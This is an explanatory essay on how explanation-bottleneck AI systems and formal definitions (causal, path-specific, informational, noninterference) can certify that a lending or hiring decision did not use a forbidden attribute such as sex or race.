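# Certifying that a decision did not use forbidden information: what explanation bottlenecks can guarantee

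## What it means to certify that a decision did not use something

A non-use certificate is evidence, or at best a proof, that a decision did not use a named piece of forbidden information, in a form that someone other than the decision-maker can check. Forbidden information may be an attribute of a person, such as race or sex, or an input the decision-maker was not supposed to see, such as a withheld document. In a typical case, a woman whose loan application was rejected asks the bank to show that her sex played no part. AI systems with an explanation bottleneck look well suited to such requests. They first produce an explanation (selected words, a list of named concepts or a written rationale) and then compute the answer from that explanation alone. If her sex does not appear in the explanation, it seems that the answer cannot have depended on it, though how far that inference holds depends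 on exactly what the bank is trying to show.

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card, a credit card underwritten by Goldman Sachs, had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the state regulator asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination, and the bank named factors such as credit score, indebtedness, income and missed payments. The regulator also examined whether the decisions had used sex. It found that the bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its lending policy and statistical model, and the regulator's own analysis of data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants did not show violations of fair lending law.

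The bank's list of factors is a claim about reasoning, because it says that the bank reached the decision for those reasons. The statement that the model did not consider sex is an exclusion claim, meaning that this information played no part. A bank can support either claim without supporting the other. It could prove that nothing in the process had access to an applicant's sex without telling her why it turned her down. It could also give her true reasons, such as heavy debts and a short credit history, when her sex had also affected the decision. A list of true reasons rules out sex only if the list is complete, and saying that it is complete is itself an exclusion claim about everything not on the list.

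A claim about reasoning must therefore support a much wider range of predictions than an exclusion claim. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if reading it helps people better predict what the model would answer in similar cases. An applicant who learns that her debts were the reason for a decision should be able to work out roughly what would happen if she paid half of them off. In its simplest form, an exclusion claim implies only that a different entry for sex, with everything else the same, would have left the answer unchanged.

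That may be enough for an overseer. Federal and New York law bar lenders from considering an applicant's sex, and a regulator who enforces the ban needs to know whether the bank obeyed it, whatever its other reasons were. The bank may also have good grounds for keeping those reasons secret. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point to underwriting formulas that are trade secrets, and to tax audits, where publishing the signs of evasion would help evaders hide them. They describe cryptographic methods that let a decision-maker prove that a secret policy has some property, such as blindness to race in credit underwriting, without disclosing the policy. They treat whether the policy is well justified or soundly reasoned as a separate challenge. Such a proof may not satisfy the applicant, because a bank that is provably blind to sex can still refuse her for a foolish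 reason, and she may want reasons she can act on.

An exclusion claim becomes a certificate only when somebody can check it without assuming good faith. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) describes an employer, Alice, who hires by algorithm, may not use a protected attribute and claims to have used only the other data. Bob has to check her decisions without access to the algorithm. The paper assumes that Alice is not secretly using the attribute and lying about it, while conceding that lying might be more plausible, though much harder to detect. Bob therefore tests for disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes from rules that look neutral, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether Alice used the attribute itself or something with the same effect. This is a reasonable way to protect groups, but it does not answer the woman at the bank, who asked about the inputs to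 her own decision. To give her an answer that holds up even if Alice is dishonest, Bob needs to see inside the system, have a proof about its internals, or control its inputs.

### The parts of an explanation bottleneck

Suppose the bank uses an explanation bottleneck. The input is the woman's whole file, which includes the application form, her credit record and perhaps a covering letter. An explanation writer reads the file and produces an explanation, such as "debt high relative to income; two missed payments in the past year". A predictor reads only this explanation and returns the answer, "reject".

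Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) built text classifiers on this plan in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their explanation writer, often called the selector, extracts snippets of a document, and they train a separate predictor on those snippets alone. They call the result faithful by construction because the predictor has no access to the rest of the text. Part of their motive is close to the loan applicant's. They point out that a model may be relying on gender or another sensitive attribute, and that nobody can tell if its explanations are unfaithful. But their guarantee covers only the predictor. The explanation writer has access to the full document, and nothing in the design prevents it from quoting missed payments more often when the applicant is a woman.

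Many explanations of AI decisions are less closely connected to the answer than an explanation bottleneck requires. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) distinguishes post-hoc methods, which explain a model that is already trained and fixed, from self-explanatory models, which have a built-in explanation module. A built-in module does not necessarily create a bottleneck. In most of the vision-and-language models that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) discusses, one module predicts the answer and another then uses that answer to write an explanation, as a loan officer might decide first and write the letter later. The structure of such a system does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful. In the alternative design, one model writes the explanation first, and a separate model predicts the label solely from it.

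Writing the explanation before the prediction is not sufficient either. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) treats this order as the minimum requirement for asking whether the prediction causally depends on the explanation. A predictor that receives the application form along with the explanation can still get the applicant's sex from the form. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents image classifiers that predict a label from text they have generated about the picture, but in the main version the classifier also receives image embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the picture. Following earlier models, it uses these embeddings to make up for missing concepts. They may improve accuracy, but they also allow something in the picture to affect the label without appearing in the text. The paper also tests a classifier that works from the text alone, and only that version is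 a bottleneck in the strict sense.

### Redaction, proxies and leakage

Redaction means removing forbidden information from the input before the decider or the explanation writer sees it. Examiners who mark scripts under candidate numbers instead of names work from redacted input. The bank could similarly delete the sex field from every application.

A redacted file may still contain a proxy, which is a permitted feature or combination of features that predicts the forbidden attribute. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) gives the example of a bank that uses zip code instead of race to decide who is eligible for a loan, with a very similar effect to using race. The woman's file could reveal her sex through her first name, her occupation or a gap in her employment. *Blind Justice* (2018) raises this as a significant concern about simply leaving out sensitive attributes,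 since people can often reconstruct them accurately from the remaining features.

A feature is not suspect merely because it correlates with a forbidden attribute. Income correlates with sex, but a lender that ignored income would make poor lending decisions. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* argues that such associations are so common that a definition of use forbidding all of them would be too restrictive to enforce. The paper instead looks for proxy use, a step inside the decision procedure whose result both predicts the forbidden attribute and affects the outcome.

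A different problem, specific to explanations, is leakage, which is information that an explanation carries beyond what its words or concepts mean to a human reader. German job references are an everyday example. The IHK, the German chamber of commerce and industry, tells employers that they may not use coded or double-edged phrases that sound kinder than they are meant. It also notes that fixed formulas for rating performance have become customary and are comparable to a scale of marks. A personnel manager can therefore read a grade in a phrase that looks like mild praise to someone who doesn't know the convention.

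An explanation writer and a predictor that learn together can develop their own convention. Camburu gives a toy model that scores film reviews. When a review contains "very good", the selector passes on only "very" and the model returns the top score of 1. When it contains "not good", the selector passes on "not" and the score is −0.8. A review with a plain "good" yields "good" and 0.8, and any other review yields no words and a score of 0. A person who sees "very" as the whole explanation can't tell that the score also depended on "good", which the selector never passed on. Similarly, if the explanations for loan decisions used "steady employment" for women and "stable employment" for men, a human reader would see no difference, but the predictor would receive the applicant's sex every time.

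Proxies and leakage need different remedies because they have different origins. Zip codes would predict race even if nobody had ever built a credit model, so a proxy can carry information about race into a decision even when every part of the system works as intended. Leakage arises inside the system, through what the explanation mentions and how it is worded, so a designer can at least try to prevent it.

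### Three places to impose an exclusion

The bank can redact forbidden information from the input before anything reads it. The main attraction of redaction is that a checker need not understand the model, only establish what went into it. An explanation writer also cannot leak what it never received, directly or through a proxy. But redaction leaves proxies in the input, and it is harder when the file includes free text, because a covering letter may mention maternity leave even after the sex field is deleted. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) treats using a protected characteristic in training as acceptable, since it can help to enforce non-discrimination, so long as the finished model does not need it to decide. The survey adds that if a model built without any access to the characteristic does not discriminate, this is a matter of chance. A bank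 that promises redaction should therefore state whether it means redaction in training, in deciding or in both.

Another option is to let the explanation writer see the whole file but restrict what its explanation may pass to the predictor. The checker must then confirm that the predictor has no other access to the file and examine the explanations for the forbidden information. This arrangement suits cases in which the writer cannot work from a redacted file, and it leaves a readable record of every decision. It is also the arrangement most exposed to leakage, because the writer sees the forbidden information and only the restriction on the explanation keeps that information from reaching the predictor.

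The bank can also leave the design alone and have someone analyse the finished model. *FairProof* (2024) takes this approach with neural networks. An algorithm with full access to the model's weights computes a certificate for a particular person, which gives a distance within which the classification does not depend on the sensitive features. Anyone whose other features lie that close to hers gets the same result, whatever their sex. For the common type of network it considers, the naive method is infeasible because it takes time exponential in the number of hidden neurons. Kroll and colleagues argue that any analysis of an existing program is incomplete, and that observers can be certain of a property only if the designers built the system to guarantee it. Their argument concerns programs of every kind, and a network of fixed size is easier to analyse, so it counts more against relying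 on analysis everywhere than against analysing a particular credit model.

A *FairProof*-style certificate covers only the sex entry itself, so a model that relied on a proxy for sex could pass. Other analyses look for the proxy. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* argues that it is hard to tell proxy use from harmless correlation by measuring associations from outside the program, and that identifying the exact proxy inside the program helps people judge whether its use is appropriate. Neither redaction nor a clean-looking explanation identifies the proxy.

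### One decision or a whole model

The woman asked about her own application, and the bank could answer by rerunning her file with the sex entry reversed. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a decision-maker proving, without revealing its formula, that a credit score would have been the same if the subject's gender were reversed. Such a certificate covers one decision. Suppose a model considers sex only for applicants under 25. A woman of 40 would receive a valid certificate, and a regulator who collected a hundred like hers would still not know that the model treats young women differently. The distance in a *FairProof* certificate extends the claim to applicants who resemble her, but not to everyone.

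A certificate for the whole model concerns the policy itself, for instance that it uses certain inputs only for certain purposes. Kroll and colleagues mention a system for screening job applicants that may use gender to keep statistics but not to screen. With a bottleneck, the wiring ensures for every applicant that the predictor gets information from the file only through the explanation. But finding that one applicant's explanation omits her sex certifies only her case. The next applicant's explanation has to be checked too, unless the bank can show that the explanation writer never passes sex on.

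A whole-model certificate helps the woman only if the certified model is the one that rejected her. *Blind Justice* warns that a modeller could train a fair model and then use a different one in practice. *Accountable Algorithms* addresses this with cryptographic commitments, which fix a file's contents at a given date without revealing them. The bank would publish separate commitments to its policy, her data and the decision. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement without disclosing the secrets behind it, would then show that applying the policy to her data produces that decision. *FairProof* likewise has the model's owner commit to the model before deployment, so that everyone can be sure the same model is used for them all.

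The cryptography does not determine what the bank should have proved. Kroll and colleagues caution that verification shows only that software matches its specification, which may be incomplete or unlawful. A bank could correctly prove that its model never reads the sex field, even though the regulator had meant to forbid proxies for sex as well.

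## Causal, path-specific and informational definitions of non-use

A regulator and a bank can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it used an applicant's sex, because "use" has several precise meanings. Causal definitions count an attribute as used if the decision would have been different had the attribute been different. Path-specific definitions apply the same test to only some of the routes by which the attribute can reach the decision. Informational definitions count the attribute as used if knowing the decision helps someone guess it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports a similar split in earlier work on proxies, where definitions are based variously on statistical dependence, causal effect and intention.

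A small example shows how far the definitions diverge. Let A be an attribute that the bank may not use, with values 0 and 1, and suppose that a fair coin settles which value each applicant has. Let P be the applicant's neighbourhood, also coded 0 or 1. Segregated housing makes A a cause of P, and the two match for 90% of applicants. The decision D is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The bank is considering two rules:

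- The neighbourhood rule approves an applicant if P = 1.
- The coin rule tosses a separate fair coin C for each applicant and approves if exactly one of A and C is 1. Logicians write this as "A exclusive-or C". When the toss is 0 the rule approves only members of group 1, and when the toss is 1 it approves only members of group 0.

### Changing the attribute and holding the rest fixed

The simplest causal definition forbids a direct effect. If f is the decision rule and x stands for all the other inputs, then for every x and every pair of values a and a′:

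f(a, x) = f(a′, x)

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) defines an input as unused if every outcome that is possible with one value of the input is also possible with every other value, while the remaining inputs stay the same. This is like rerunning one applicant's file with the sex entry reversed, but for every possible file. A United States appeals court took a similar view in 1996, when it held that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race and everything else had been the same (quoted in Nabi and Shpitser, *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, 2017).

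The neighbourhood rule passes this test because it never reads A, so the direct effect of A on the decision is 0. The coin rule fails for every applicant because reversing A while holding the toss fixed reverses the decision.

A rule can have no direct effect of race and still reproduce discrimination. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) describes hypothetical loan clerks who set interest rates by the formula "base rate − salary − race", with race coded so that white applicants pay less. Someone then trains a model on the clerks' decisions but leaves race out of the data. If zip code correlates with race at strength r, and salary does not correlate with race, the model learns "base rate − salary − r × zip code". The direct effect of race is zero, but the model still reproduces the clerks' discrimination through zip code, in proportion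 to r.

### Letting the consequences change too

Counterfactual fairness closes that gap by changing the attribute together with everything it causes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where she belonged to a different group. Write D(a) for the decision that would result if A were set to a, and X for her other recorded features. The definition requires, for every possible decision d and every other value a′:

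Pr(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = Pr(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person, with features x and actual group a. To compute the right-hand side, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature arises from its causes and from unobserved background factors. The analyst infers the person's background factors from their record, sets A to the other value, and recomputes every feature that depends on A, and then the decision.

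In the example, setting everyone's A to 1 would put 90% of applicants in neighbourhood 1, where the neighbourhood rule would approve them. Setting A to 0 would put 10% there. The total effect of A is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the rule fails badly when judged by total effect, even though A has no direct effect on its decisions.

That figure is an average, so it does not determine how many individual decisions depend on A. Two different accounts fit the data exactly. In the first, 90% of applicants would always live where their group mostly lives and 10% would always live in the other neighbourhood, so changing A would move everybody. In the second, 80% follow their group, 10% would live in neighbourhood 0 whatever their group, and 10% would live in neighbourhood 1. The share of applicants whose decision depends on their group could therefore be anything from 80% to 100%, and more records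 on A and P would not narrow the range. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations behind a counterfactual are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and advise treating whatever survives testing as conjecture.

More surprisingly, a counterfactually fair model may have to read the forbidden attribute. Kusner and colleagues give the case of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, the preference for red is X = αA + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where U is aggressiveness. An insurer that predicts accidents from X alone will overcharge that race. If it uses both X and A, ordinary regression produces the predictor

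(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

in which the term in A cancels the part of X that race caused. This predictor is counterfactually fair, but it has a direct effect: reverse the race entry, keep the car the same colour, and the price changes. The race-blind predictor has no direct effect and is counterfactually unfair. A company that promises both kinds of non-use for the same model may be promising something it cannot deliver with the features it has.

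The definition also leaves few features to base a decision on. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 American law students without the influence of race and sex. They believed that both attributes affected entrance scores and earlier grades, so they could not use those scores and grades directly, and instead estimated a hidden variable that they called knowledge. The typical prediction error rose from 0.873 with all features to 0.929, or to 0.918 under stronger assumptions, which is a modest loss of accuracy if their causal model is right. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) study a stricter requirement, that each individual's decision stay exactly the same when the attribute changes. They prove that when all the variables are discrete, almost every causal model allows this only for decisions based on features that the attribute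 does not influence, so if race influences everything in the file, the bank must give every applicant the same answer.

### Permitted and forbidden routes

Many people would not want to remove every influence of an attribute. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men who applied for graduate study, mainly because women applied more often to departments with high rejection rates. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, judge that an effect of sex through the choice of department is not unfair, but that it would be unfair for an admissions office to mark women down. *SPARC* (2024) similarly argues that a medical model that ignored every effect of sex would discard real evidence, because some diseases occur mostly in one sex.

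Path-specific definitions separate the routes. Let M be a feature on one of them, such as the department. The expression D(a, M(a′)) stands for the decision if the attribute were a while M kept the value it would have had under a′. Nabi and Shpitser offer a nicotine patch as a physical counterpart, because it gives a person the nicotine of a smoker and the smoke exposure of a non-smoker. With E for the average over the population, the total effect splits in two:

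Direct effect = E[D(a, M(a′))] − E[D(a′)]

Indirect effect = E[D(a)] − E[D(a, M(a′))]

For the neighbourhood rule, with P in place of M, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 0.8. With more routes, the analyst uses the same method to get the path-specific effect, setting the attribute to a along the forbidden routes and to a′ along the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out that the path-specific definition becomes counterfactual fairness if every route is forbidden.

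Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, suggest two ways to sort the routes. On what they call the sceptic viewpoint, every route from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a feature whose dependence on the attribute people accept as non-discriminatory. On the benevolent viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a feature that somebody has designated as a proxy. (They use "proxy" more narrowly than usual, for a feature that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision.) The test for such a proxy is whether setting it by hand changes the distribution of decisions:

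Pr(D | do(P = p)) = Pr(D | do(P = p′))

Here "do" means setting P by intervention rather than observing its value. The neighbourhood rule passes if the bank classifies neighbourhood as a resolving variable. If the bank instead classifies it as a proxy, the same rule on the same data fails by the largest possible margin, because setting P to 1 guarantees approval and setting it to 0 guarantees rejection.

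Researchers also disagree about what to do with a forbidden effect once they have found it. Nabi and Shpitser train the model under a constraint that keeps the effect between two chosen bounds, which may both be zero, and average over the features that carry it. Chiappa and Gillam object that the averaging throws away what those features reveal about the individual. They prefer to correct the features. Suppose that A affects the decision both directly and by changing M, and that M in turn affects another feature, L. In a linear model the forbidden effect is

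direct effect of A + (effect of A on M) × (effect of M on D + effect of M on L × effect of L on D)

and they subtract this amount from the ordinary prediction for a member of the affected group. Her own unusual strengths or weaknesses stay in the calculation. Like the insurer's predictor, though, the corrected model has to know which group she belongs to.

A causal diagram can show that a route exists, and data may show how much influence travels along it. Whether that influence is acceptable is a moral or legal judgment, which someone has to make before doing the mathematics. Nabi and Shpitser observe that a physical fitness test may be a proper requirement for construction work but not for accountancy, although sex affects the result in the same way. Kusner and colleagues defend the Berkeley route by arguing that applicants chose their departments freely, and that this choice overrides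 any cultural background that shaped it. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects could draw the same diagram and forbid the route. A path-specific certificate should therefore state who classified the routes and why, since a reader who rejects the classification has no reason to accept the certificate.

Grabowicz and colleagues raise the further problem that these definitions do not limit how much influence may pass along a permitted route. If a lender shows that neighbourhood has some legitimate bearing on the value of a mortgaged house, that route is permitted, and the lender can then give neighbourhood any weight, including the one that best reproduces a racial preference. Redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole districts, worked this way, and a certificate that covers only the forbidden routes would not detect it.

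### What the decision reveals about the attribute

Informational definitions dispense with causes and compare the decision with the attribute directly. The basic requirement is independence, which the fairness literature calls demographic parity:

Pr(D = d | A = 0) = Pr(D = d | A = 1)

Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's work on communication in the 1940s, expresses the size of any departure in bits:

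I(D; A) = H(A) − H(A | D)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the decision, and H(A | D) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is zero exactly when D and A are independent. In the example, the two groups are equally likely, so H(A) is 1 bit. Under the neighbourhood rule, an approved applicant belongs to group 1 with probability 0.9, and a rejected applicant belongs to group 0 with the same probability. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the decision provides about 0.53 bits of information about the attribute.

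Under the coin rule, the bank approves half of each group. Learning that an applicant was approved therefore reveals nothing about her group, and the mutual information between group and decision is 0. Yet changing her group would have reversed the bank's decision.

A conditional version, I(D; A | X), measures how much the decision reveals about the attribute to someone who already knows X. Under the neighbourhood rule, the decision reveals nothing more once the neighbourhood, P, is known, because P determines the decision. A bank that may use P can therefore report zero. Under the coin rule, the decision reveals the attribute completely to someone who knows the toss, so the figure is 1 bit. In both cases, conditioning on all the other inputs gives the same verdict as the direct-effect test. This agreement holds only for combinations of inputs that occur, since data cannot show how a rule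 treats the others. Other choices of X give other standards. Equalised odds, a widely used criterion that Kilbertus and colleagues discuss, requires the decision to be independent of the attribute given the true outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. Choosing X means choosing which differences between groups are allowed to appear in decisions, so it involves a moral judgment similar to the one about routes.

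### Why neither family contains the other

The two rules show that causal and informational guarantees differ. Under the neighbourhood rule, the attribute has no direct effect on the decision, but the decision still leaks 0.53 bits about it. The coin rule leaks nothing, even though its decision depends on the attribute in every case.

The total effect caught the neighbourhood rule, but it would miss the same rule if A did not influence where people live and both A and P followed from where an applicant's grandparents settled. Changing A alone would then leave P and the decision unchanged, so the total effect would be zero, but P would still match A 90% of the time and the decision would still carry 0.53 bits about A. Fawkes and Evans prove that a decision which never changes with the attribute is guaranteed to be independent of it only after conditioning on suitable common causes. Kusner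 and colleagues would reply that the forbidden attribute was badly chosen. They argue that if an applicant's race is protected, her mother's race should be too. That rule is sensible for race, but the bank has to know the relevant ancestors and include them.

The gap is wider in the other direction. Compare the coin rule with a bank that ignores A and approves everyone whose toss comes up 1. Both banks approve half of each group, so a regulator with complete records of groups and decisions, but not of tosses, could not tell them apart. Yet changing an applicant's group would always change the decision under the coin rule and would never change it at the second bank. Fawkes and Evans show that, in general, no set of statistical independences places any bound on how often a decision would stay the same if the attribute changed. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even when everyone has agreed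 which features are acceptable, no criterion based only on the joint statistics of attribute, features and outcome can determine in general whether the statistically best predictor uses a forbidden route.

The coin rule is artificial, but confounding can hide an effect in more ordinary data. Nabi and Shpitser construct a hiring example in which prior convictions are the forbidden information. The employer hires 5.95% of applicants with a conviction and 5.15% of those without. These rates are close because the employer's preference for men offsets a strong aversion to convictions, which almost all the men and almost none of the women in this population have. If convictions were assigned at random, the employer would hire 3.5% of applicants with a conviction and 12.5% of those without under the same policy.

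Counterfactual fairness can fall on either side of this divide, depending on what the bank records. Its published form compares probabilities. If the toss is not recorded, an applicant's chance of approval under the coin rule is one half whichever group she belongs to, so the rule passes. If the toss is among her recorded features, the rule fails. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version, which requires the decision to be identical with probability 1 whichever group the applicant belongs to. The coin rule fails this version whether or not the toss is recorded. They preferred the original as more elegant, and thought it unclear whether adding independent randomness would itself be unfair. The stricter version is safer for a certificate, because a bank should not be able to pass by failing to keep records. A test of the average total effect of A is weaker than even the published form.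 That effect is zero under the coin rule, because the applicants who gain from a change of group balance those who lose.

Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that anyone can trivially modify an algorithm that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this equivalence. Even if such a modification always exists, a bank cannot certify that its current, unmodified model would treat an applicant the same way in another group just by showing that the model satisfies demographic parity.

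### Hiding an attribute from a limited reader

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited skill, who extracts every pattern in the data. Real predictors are more limited, and a designer may be content to hide an attribute from them alone. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, study this weaker promise, using a measure from earlier work by Xu and colleagues. Choose a family V of predictive models and let X be the representation, a list of numbers that encodes a text or a person. Then

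I_V(X → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | X)

The first term is the lowest average error any model in V can reach when predicting A without X, and the second is the lowest with X. The error measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the difference between the terms is below some small threshold, the representation is guarded against V. Log-linear guardedness takes V to be the log-linear models, which compute weighted sums of the inputs and turn them into probabilities. Designers often aim for this by erasing sex from a representation with linear methods, hoping that a simple classifier built on top will not use it.

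Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the hope is justified in one setting. If the attribute and the classifier's answer both have two possible values, and the models round their probabilities to two levels, the answers reveal no more to such a model than the threshold allows. The guarantee fails when the classifier has more possible answers. For example, a representation could be points spread evenly over a map, with women in the north-east and south-west quarters and men in the other two. No weighted sum of the two coordinates gives better probabilities for sex than the overall proportions, so the map is guarded. But a four-way classifier can label each point with its quarter by computing weighted sums and choosing the largest, and anyone who reads the label knows the person's sex. As in the coin rule, the two coordinates reveal sex fully when combined but not at all separately.

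Their experiments used short biographies, encoded by the language model BERT, from which they had erased gender with a linear method. Two-way classifiers for 15 pairs of professions revealed little about gender. They then trained classifiers with more labels to reveal as much about gender as possible, and 4 to 8 labels were enough to recover it perfectly. These labels did not stand for professions, so the result shows that a classifier on the guarded representation can leak gender, but not that one trained for an ordinary task would leak as much. If the model's builder might be dishonest, a certificate has to rule out the existence of any such leaking classifier. If the representation hid gender from a reader of unlimited skill, no classifier built on it could reveal gender, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, but that theorem does not generally hold for readers of limited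 skill. A designer who claims that an explanation hides sex should therefore say which readers it hides sex from, and should include the predictor that will read it.

### Noninterference

Computer security has its own definition of non-use, called noninterference, which is older than the fairness literature. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for systems that serve several users, some of whom must not learn what others are doing. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, it has supplied the formal basis for military security policies with several levels of clearance. As Tschantz, Datta and colleagues restate the definition in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014), if any two sequences of inputs are identical after the secret inputs are deleted, the untrusted user must see identical outputs from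 both.

For a single decision, noninterference is the direct-effect test, with the attribute as the secret input and the rest of the file as the public input. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a probabilistic system has interference if and only if its secret inputs can have a causal effect on its visible outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. The neighbourhood rule satisfies noninterference because the attribute has no direct effect on its decisions. The rule would fail only if the analyst also labelled neighbourhood as secret.

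Whether the coin rule passes again depends on how the analyst treats the toss. If the toss is a public input, the rule interferes. If it is randomness inside the system, the rule passes, because the probabilistic version of the definition compares only the chances of each output. A security engineer would accept that result, since combining a secret with a private coin toss is a standard way to encrypt it. The applicant would not, because she is complaining about how the bank treated her, whereas security protects a secret from someone who watches the output. McLean draws a related distinction in *Security Models and Information Flow*, which argues that nondeducibility, one rival to noninterference, is really a theory of information sharing, and proposes a separate theory of information flow in which causal factors matter.

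Tschantz and colleagues also prove that, except in trivial cases, an outside analyst cannot soundly certify noninterference if they can supply some inputs and watch some outputs but cannot look inside the system or reset it. Another system could have produced the same outputs during the test and still respond to a secret that the analyst never tried. Repeated experiments can give strong statistical evidence that a system uses an input, but proving that it does not requires access to the internals. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives such a proof, for a form of noninterference in programs that call language models.

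### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Some critics object that several of these definitions rest on an experiment nobody can perform or even describe. A doctor can give or withhold a drug, but it is unclear what it would mean to change a woman's race and leave her otherwise the same person. Kilbertus and colleagues call such interventions notoriously hard to conceptualise, especially for individuals, and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that anyone applying counterfactual fairness must first choose which alternative worlds count and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. For example, they would have to decide whether the woman of another race would have grown up in the same town or had the same parents.

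Kusner and colleagues reply that it would be counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for a bundle of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could perform them all at once. Researchers have already carried out some of these. In a well-known kind of study described by Nabi and Shpitser, employers receive identical résumés under names that sound white or African American, which changes what the employer perceives without changing the applicant. Kilbertus and colleagues are more cautious and recommend defining interventions on proxies such as names, which are easier to specify than interventions on race itself.

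The résumé studies show that parts of the bundle are manageable, but they do not settle what belongs in it, and the neighbourhood example shows how much can depend on that. The objection is therefore strong against counterfactual fairness and against path-specific definitions whose paths run through a person's life. It is weak against the direct-effect test and noninterference when the decider is a computer program, because the intervention is then on an entry in a file, and anyone with access to the program can make it. The objection does not apply to informational definitions, because they involve no intervention.

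The table sets the definitions side by side.

| Definition | What it permits | Data or assumptions it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct effect | Any use of other features, including proxies | Access to the program, or the ability to rerun it with one entry changed | The neighbourhood rule; redlining by zip code |
| Counterfactual fairness | Decisions based on what the attribute does not cause, and corrections that read the attribute | A full causal model, partly untestable | Proxies that share a cause with the attribute; in its probabilistic form, the coin rule with unrecorded tosses |
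| No path-specific effect | Influence along routes that somebody has approved | A causal model and a moral or legal classification of routes | Excessive weight on an approved route |
| Independence (zero mutual information) | Any procedure whose results are statistically unrelated to the attribute | Records of attributes and decisions | The coin rule; effects that confounding hides |
| Conditional independence | Group differences that the chosen features account for | The same records, plus a choice of features to condition on | Proxies among the chosen features; combinations of inputs that never occur |
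| Guardedness against a family of readers | Information that those readers cannot extract | A named family of readers and data to test them on | Readers outside the family, including classifiers with several labels |
| Noninterference | Any use of inputs labelled public | A model of the system and a correct labelling of its inputs | Proxies labelled public; in its probabilistic form, the coin rule with internal tosses |

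## What a bottleneck can and cannot guarantee about excluded information

An explanation bottleneck comes with a guarantee of the informational kind. Suppose the predictor computes the answer Y from the explanation E and from nothing else. Then, for any attribute A,

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; E)

The answer cannot reveal more about an applicant's sex than the explanation does, so if the explanation reveals nothing, neither does the answer. This is the data-processing inequality applied to the chain A → E → Y. It holds for every predictor, however complicated, whether or not its builder acted in good faith.

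The proof takes a few lines. Lecture notes from UMass Amherst use the chain rule, which allows two ways of dividing up what E and Y together reveal about A:

I(A; E, Y) = I(A; E) + I(A; Y | E)

I(A; E, Y) = I(A; Y) + I(A; E | Y)

The predictor's only input is E, so the answer Y adds no information about A once E is known, and I(A; Y | E) is zero. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(A; E) = I(A; Y) + I(A; E | Y). The last term is never negative, so I(A; Y) cannot exceed I(A; E). This also holds if the predictor is randomized, provided that its randomness is independent of the applicant.

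### From bits to approval rates

A regulator is more likely to count approvals than bits. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, point out that the data-processing inequality alone implies nothing about the difference in approval rates between two groups. That takes a further step. Write p₁(e) and p₀(e) for the share of each group that receives explanation e, and g(e) for the predictor's chance of approving an applicant with that explanation. The gap in approval rates is

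| Σ g(e) × [p₁(e) − p₀(e)] |

where the sum runs over all possible explanations. A predictor that wanted the largest gap in favour of group 1 would approve exactly those explanations that are more common in group 1. The gap would then equal the total variation distance between the two groups' explanations:

TV = ½ Σ | p₁(e) − p₀(e) |

The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' explanations is 0 when both groups receive the same explanations in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no explanation in common. TV is the largest gap between the groups that any predictor can produce from the explanations. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses the same bound for learned representations.

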